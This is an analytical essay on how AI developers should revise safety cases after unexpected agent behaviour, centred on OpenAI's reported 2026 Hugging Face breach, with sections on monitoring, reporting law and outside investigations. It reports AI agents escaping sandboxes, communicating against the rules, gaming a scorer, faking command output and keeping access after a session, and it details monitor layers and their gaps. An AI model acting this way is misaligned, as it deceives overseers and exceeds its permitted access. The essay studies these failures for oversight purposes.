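Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The leaders who handled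 the July repair did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

These lapses affect the claim that the test environment was closed, and also any claim that relies on a person to read an alert and stop a run. Such claims depend on the same procedures, however good the alert is. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

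There is little outside evidence on this point. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the week of the attack. Most of the missed warnings came earlier, so what outsiders know about them comes mainly from OpenAI.

### How far OpenAI's revision spread

OpenAI started with containment. Straight after the incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write. The technical report describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of computers. OpenAI also promises to isolate, restrict or replace supporting services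 so that none of them can be used to bypass both layers, which addresses the common-cause problem.

In August, some research work could still fetch live web pages with case-by-case approval. By November, after its September halt, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began. In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations with tools. It estimated that monitoring would need roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within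 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

OpenAI described the coverage differently in October. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI as saying that the system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as the newer GPT-6 Astra, but only "most workloads" for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Sol presumably belongs to the second group. Either OpenAI had not fully met its August requirement, or it was counting a wider range of work, and outsiders can't tell which.

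Monitors that run in sequence can all miss the same behaviour. Diario TI describes a system in which simple probes look for worrying patterns inside the model and pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model, which can pass them to an investigating agent. If the probes overlook an action, the later layers normally don't examine it. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag. If the probes missed every instance of a new kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur 59 times for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of being sent at least one instance.

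OpenAI also began to ask for more evidence of alignment during training. It reviewed the training behind the internal research model that had driven most of the July activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

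OpenAI therefore plans to test alignment throughout a model's life, even if the model never leaves the company, and to set thresholds for intervening during training. This revision goes well beyond the containment claim because it changes what OpenAI believes its training produces.

In August the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model's capabilities call for, to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

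### Changes that came from Astra instead

Some of these changes would probably have happened without the incident, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

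| Change | What OpenAI attributes it to |
|---|---|
| Pause on research runs that execute code, followed by stronger isolation | The incident |
| Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools, from Sol's level upwards | Mainly the incident |
| Alignment tests for models that only OpenAI uses | The incident |
| Strictest security level for work with Astra and other cyber models | Astra's capability |
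| Monitoring of all use of Astra with tools | Astra's capability |
| Encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test it must pass before staff use it | Astra's capability |
| Two-week training pause and delay to the largest run | Both |
| Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Both |

OpenAI's system card for Astra sets out the encryption and the compulsory alignment test, and applies them to "Astra and similar models". Press coverage has tended to merge the two causes, the breach and Astra's capability. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) names the breach in its headline and Astra's capability in its summary.

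Anyone using OpenAI as an example of how far to revise after a surprise should leave out the changes that came from Astra alone, because the framework had planned for the capability that led to them. The remaining revision was still large. It affected containment, monitoring and training, and it reached models that were less capable than Astra or not for sale.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, approves of some items in OpenAI's plan but still considers its response too shallow. He thinks the company wrongly treats its problem as mostly prosaic, and he complains that its technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

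One passage in that report gives his criticism some support. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But these conditions were not independent, so the combination need not be rare even if each condition is. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. If impossible tasks make agents both persist and look for help, the combination will recur wherever agents are given impossible tasks.

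### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a test in which the company replayed activity recorded in July with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services.

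The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. For its investigation, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, they had an advantage they would not have against an unfamiliar attack.

The September escape was a fairer test, because it happened after the changes and nobody had staged it. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In July, a response that slow would still have left more than 27 hours. But a long warning does not help if responders decide to let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. The replay tested only whether the monitors would raise the alarm,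 not how OpenAI's staff would have responded.

### When doubt passes to other AI systems

A developer often runs several AI systems that it trained in similar ways. Suppose the coding agent's developer also sells a data-analysis agent, and discovers that the coding agent breaks rules deliberately. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the cause lies in training tasks that both agents shared. The data agent has a 70% chance of having the same tendency if the cause lies in those tasks, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is therefore 57%, even though the data agent has done nothing unusual. If the developer then traces the cause to tasks that the data agent was not trained on, the chance falls to 5%.

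Which claims come into doubt depends on what the systems share. Two agents with the same training may have the same tendencies. If two agents run in the same sandbox, a hole in it affects both safety cases, even if their training was quite different. A model trained on an older model's answers can also inherit a problem from it, which is why OpenAI's new alignment tests cover models that serve as teachers.

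After the July break-in, doubt about OpenAI's internal research model clearly applied to Sol too. The internal model drove most of the break-in, but agents running on Sol also took part. When customers use Sol, OpenAI relies more on the safeguards around the model than on the model's own restraint. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the rate without them. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. If these results hold up, they support continued use of Codex, but they don't remove the doubt about Sol itself, and customers who run Sol with weaker safeguards get less protection.

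Astra took no part in the incident, and OpenAI tested whether it would behave the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how staff placed tempting targets in the systems surrounding the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried to, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

Astra's result is informative because Sol's failures show that the test can bring out the behaviour. If Astra were as prone to the behaviour as Sol, the chance of seeing no attempts in 20 tests would be less than one in ten million. Few developers will have such clear evidence that a successor differs from the model that failed.

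The test still leaves two possibilities open. Astra may have recognised the temptation as a test, which OpenAI says newer models are better at doing. Its training had also concentrated on staying within its authorised scope, so it may have learned to resist obvious temptations without learning to resist unfamiliar ones. Tests that differ from the July incident would help with both. OpenAI's fixed tests for GPT-6.2, a later model, also cover destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

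Good behaviour by a successor also doesn't show that the old sandbox can hold it. Astra is much better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws. If a new model tries to escape a tenth as often as the old one but each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, it will escape just as often. The developer may therefore have to raise its confidence that a successor will behave well while lowering its confidence that the sandbox can contain it. Later versions need their own evidence too. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

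### Whether one layer may fail

Defenders of local repair can answer much of this well by pointing to defence in depth, in which developers use several layers of protection so that one of them may fail. OpenAI argues that if one layer of its own safeguards fails, the others help to prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. On this view, when another layer catches a failure, the safety case is working as intended, and a developer that took the failure as a reason to doubt everything would have misunderstood its own design.

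Suppose the developer of a coding agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's sandbox and monitor share a weakness that causes half of each one's failures, and a 90% chance that they fail independently. If the sandbox fails and the monitor catches the action, the probability of a shared weakness falls to about 5%, because safeguards that share a weakness are less likely to fail separately. If both fail at once, it rises to 85%. The developer should react very differently to these two events, even if neither does any harm.

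A caught failure is reassuring only if such failures happen no more often than the safety case allows. If the monitor stops an escape from the sandbox every week, the safety case's claim about the sandbox is wrong, however well the monitor works.

The reply also holds only if the other layers are running. In July, OpenAI had deliberately switched off many of its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour did not cover the evaluation. Safety therefore depended mostly on containment. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, defence in depth is a reasonable argument for leaving its products on sale, but it could not justify the research environment as it was set up.

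A developer has to repair a failed layer quickly, even if every other layer is still running. If the coding agent's sandbox stops working altogether, only the monitor is left, with its 1% miss rate, and the joint failure rate is a hundred times higher until someone notices. One week of this nearly triples the average rate for the year, and six weeks raise it about twelvefold. OpenAI's agents first got round the limits on their internet access through an internal service on 26 May, and staff did not block the vulnerable routes until early July, about six weeks later.

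## Whether the developer alone should set the size of the revision

The developer's staff trained the model, built the sandbox and can search the logs, so they are better placed than any outsider to see which claims in the safety case the unexpected behaviour affects. But the developer also supplies most of the inputs used to calculate the size of the revision, including the prior probability, the rival theories and the description of the event, and it loses money during any pause that follows.

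The coding agent's note about the closed folder shows how much these choices matter. The developer had given deliberate rule-breaking a probability of 5%, and the note had a Bayes factor of 100, which raises that probability to about 84%. A developer that wanted to keep selling the agent could argue that 5% was too high and that 1% was more accurate. It could also describe the event more broadly, as "the agent leaves a handover note of any kind". If such notes are common enough under the developer's own theory to cut the factor to 5, the same event raises the probability from 1% to only about 5%.

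| Probability of rule-breaking before the note | Bayes factor | Probability after | Risk of serious harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 84% | 0.00084 |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 0.00050 |
| 5% | 5 | 21% | 0.00021 |
| 1% | 5 | 5% | 0.00005 |

Either change alone leaves the risk above the board's limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they bring it down to half the limit. The developer may sincerely believe both changes are justified.

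The cost of a pause has the same effect. The earlier break-even figure for taking the agent off sale for a month, about $290 billion of harm, included harm to everyone. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, a pause is in its own interest only when the total harm exceeds about $2.9 trillion.

Outsiders have biases too. A regulator that is blamed for accidents, but not for keeping useful products off the market, will tend to demand too much revision. Handing over the decision also achieves little if the outsider relies on a bad assumption. The FAA was independent of Boeing, yet it let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, based on an estimate that the crash had put in doubt.

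### Triggers fixed before the event

A developer has less room to make convenient choices if it decides before release which observations will lead to which actions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, goes some way towards this. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. The framework doesn't list these conditions for any particular model.

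For the coding agent, two triggers might look like this:

| | Missed actions | Keeping access |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The monthly check of the logs finds five or more unauthorised actions that the monitor missed, or covers less than 95% of sessions | The agent does anything that would preserve its access after a session ends, whether or not harm follows |
| What the developer does within 24 hours | Limits every session to one hour | Suspends sessions on customers' live systems and sends the logs to an outside reviewer |
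| What ends the restriction | The check is complete, and the monitor catches 300 staged actions from long sessions without a miss | The reviewer agrees that the developer's explanation has passed a test with results forecast in writing, or that the safeguards work whatever the cause |

With about 80 unauthorised attempts a month, a monitor that catches 99% of them would have a month with five or more misses in fewer than 2% of years. A monitor that misses one in ten would have five or more misses in about 90% of months. Without the condition about coverage, the developer could avoid the trigger by checking fewer logs.

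A single event is enough to set off the trigger for keeping access. Someone needs to have foreseen only the broad class of behaviour that the agent's note belongs to, not the note itself. If the agent did something outside both classes, such as giving a customer false test results, someone would still have to judge it afterwards.

Fixed triggers can also force a suspension that protects nobody, for example when the developer already knows that a customer asked the agent to save a password for the next session. The developer could be allowed to override the trigger if it publishes its reasons and the reviewer agrees. Another risk is that a developer may treat any number below the threshold as acceptable. Four misses in a month are five times what the monitor claim predicts, and a developer shouldn't ignore them just because the limit is five. The triggers are better treated as a minimum response,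 with anything below them still weighed as evidence in the usual way.

The wording of a trigger can make it depend on the developer's judgement again. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, summarises voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents that three US agencies published in October 2026. The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. An action counts as instructed if it came from text an attacker planted. Whether the coding agent's note was a control incident would therefore depend on its cause, which the developer may not know for weeks. A trigger based on what the agent did avoids this delay. The practices also cover near misses, and they advise leaders to start or resume a run only after a structured risk assessment.

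A company can abandon a trigger it set for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie specified safeguards to levels of capability. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes how the 2026 version replaced these levels with a requirement for strong arguments, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. thezvi argues that the levels had mattered to outsiders because they bound the company even when keeping its word was burdensome. Under the new version, Anthropic itself judges whether its argument is good enough. Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. This concern about competition is serious, but it applies to almost any burdensome trigger that a single company adopts voluntarily.

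### Legal duties to report and to revise

A developer can report an incident promptly without changing its safety argument. Most current rules cover only the reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the reporting rules in the United States and Europe. The table lists these rules alongside any duty to revise the safety argument.

| Rule | In force from | Reporting an incident | Revising the safety argument |
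|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025 | Without undue delay; under the Code, a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and within 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Under the Code, update the model report within a reasonable time if the grounds for accepting a risk are materially undermined |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty tied to an incident; yearly review of the developer's general safety framework |
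| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No duty tied to an incident |
| US government statement | October 2026 | "Immediately" | None stated; the developer must remedy harm and prevent a recurrence |

The European duty to revise can make a developer reopen its argument, but the developer still proposes how much to change. The duty comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A model report under the Code is the nearest legal equivalent of a safety case, because it has to justify accepting the model's risks. OpenAI adopts the duty in its framework and gives three examples of what might undermine the justification: further training that changes the model's abilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after a new risk assessment.

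OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

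The American state laws also set a high threshold for what counts as a critical safety incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI agent's escape had clearly met California's definition by the end of November, and New York uses essentially the same one. Illinois does too, in a law with the same 72-hour deadline that takes effect at the start of 2027. Tam adds in *United States*, a guide for businesses, that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer failed to follow its own procedure for updating a safety argument, but compliance with a weak procedure is little evidence that the update was large enough.

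A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help when discovery is late. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and told the police in the second week of October. The Business Times reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A 15-day limit would have shortened that delay little, if at all, because most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

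The federal notification requirement followed directly from that disclosure. Anthropic had also told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told all AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its statement, reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process "not optional" but gives no deadline in hours, no definition of an incident and no penalty.

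The statement also requires "concrete safeguards" to keep the same failures from happening again. Anthropic could meet this requirement by blocking its models from government forms, without examining what the visa applications imply about its other claims.

Even so, the statement went further than earlier federal policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's new framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to notify federal officials, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

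California may go beyond incident reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, which are not law. They would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would let the state make a developer withdraw a system it would rather repair.

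### Reassessment under company policies

Company policies contain more detail than most laws on when to reassess a system, but they generally cover new capabilities more than surprising behaviour.

Under its framework of May 2026, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model at least as safe as before, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Between these checks, a serious incident or a material change in the model's risks can prompt a reassessment. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may also run lighter tests to decide whether the model needs full testing.

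The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been released, so the six-monthly check on released models would have been a poor way to catch its faults.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. As thezvi describes the policy, a new release requires an account of what has changed since the last report. If Anthropic realises that a model it uses only internally calls for such an account, it has 30 days to produce one. Both requirements concern new models. Unless the company chooses to act sooner, an account of unexpected behaviour in an old model may therefore have to wait for the next periodic report, as happened when Anthropic raised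 two risk ratings in August. thezvi considers three to six months a long time when new models come out about every two months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also bases reviews on capability. The company reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, and it has extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. They should catch a model that has become much better at hacking, but they are less suited to one that has begun to use unchanged abilities where it shouldn't.

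For the coding agent, a policy of this kind would prompt a reassessment after retraining but perhaps not after the note. A developer can fix this by also requiring a reassessment within days of unexpected behaviour.

### What outsiders could judge at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most detailed outside inquiry so far, examined the Hugging Face attack but not whether the developer had revised enough. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI on three visits in July and August. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, all about what the agents did and why. Greenblatt's own summary (2026), which has the same title, lists what the agreement did not cover, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

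The inquiry was still useful for revising a safety case. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A developer that relied on the early accounts might protect its answer keys but not its scorer.

METR also found that agents had faked the output of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes were small and easy to notice, but they cast doubt on any claim that relies on transcripts being accurate. METR's agreement didn't allow it to assess whether OpenAI had checked how that doubt affected its other safety arguments.

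OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. A hostile inquiry probably wouldn't have obtained so much within a month. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that did most of the damage, so the investigators couldn't run it to test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

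OpenAI had considerable control over the published text. It could redact any information that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version contained more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of those they had to leave out. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

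That assurance addresses the worry about hidden findings better than the worry about softened ones. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for its experiments. Concern about future access was a stronger pressure. The investigators acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for future inquiries isn't fully independent.

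One reply is to give investigators a legal right of access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. If a regulator could order such an investigation, a developer that resented one investigation could not refuse the next. It could still answer questions slowly and literally, and investigators depend on its staff to explain unfamiliar systems. Compulsory access would therefore work best as a backstop for serious cases, with voluntary inquiries continuing for the rest.

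Outside reviewers could also check the revision without rerunning the investigation. The developer could give them its old safety case, its forecasts and the revised case, and they could ask which claims it had re-examined and why it had left the others alone. They wouldn't need the model's weights or trade secrets for most of this. For the coding agent, a reviewer would quickly notice if the developer had lowered its prior for deliberate rule-breaking from 5% to 1% after the note.

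According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord. The timetable does not commit the auditors to judging how far a company revised its safety argument after an incident.

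### Making disclosure worthwhile

A developer is more tempted to hide an incident when disclosure would cost more and when it is less likely to get caught. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost the coding agent's developer $5 million in lost sales and legal fees, while getting caught concealing it would cost $40 million. Disclosure is less expensive on average only if the chance of getting caught is more than 1 in 8. Legal protection that reduced the cost of disclosure to $1 million would lower that threshold to 1 in 40.

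The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

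The Australian case is a good reason to set separate deadlines for reporting and revising. A developer can describe what happened within days, but it may need months to find the cause and decide which claims to change. If the first report has to contain the full revision, the report will be late or the revision will be careless.

The US government has started to try incentives. At a White House meeting in November, a task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg report. An unnamed official said that existing standards for punishing companies might deter them from sharing important information. A month earlier, the task force had warned companies of unspecified consequences if they failed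 to report.

A company that expects to be protected from liability has less reason to prevent incidents. Aviation limits this problem by attaching conditions to the protection. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting similar protection for AI companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had carried out the plans. This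 check comes closest to outside control over the size of a revision. But unless the person checking could also challenge the plan, a developer could pass by carrying out a plan that left out the most doubtful claims.
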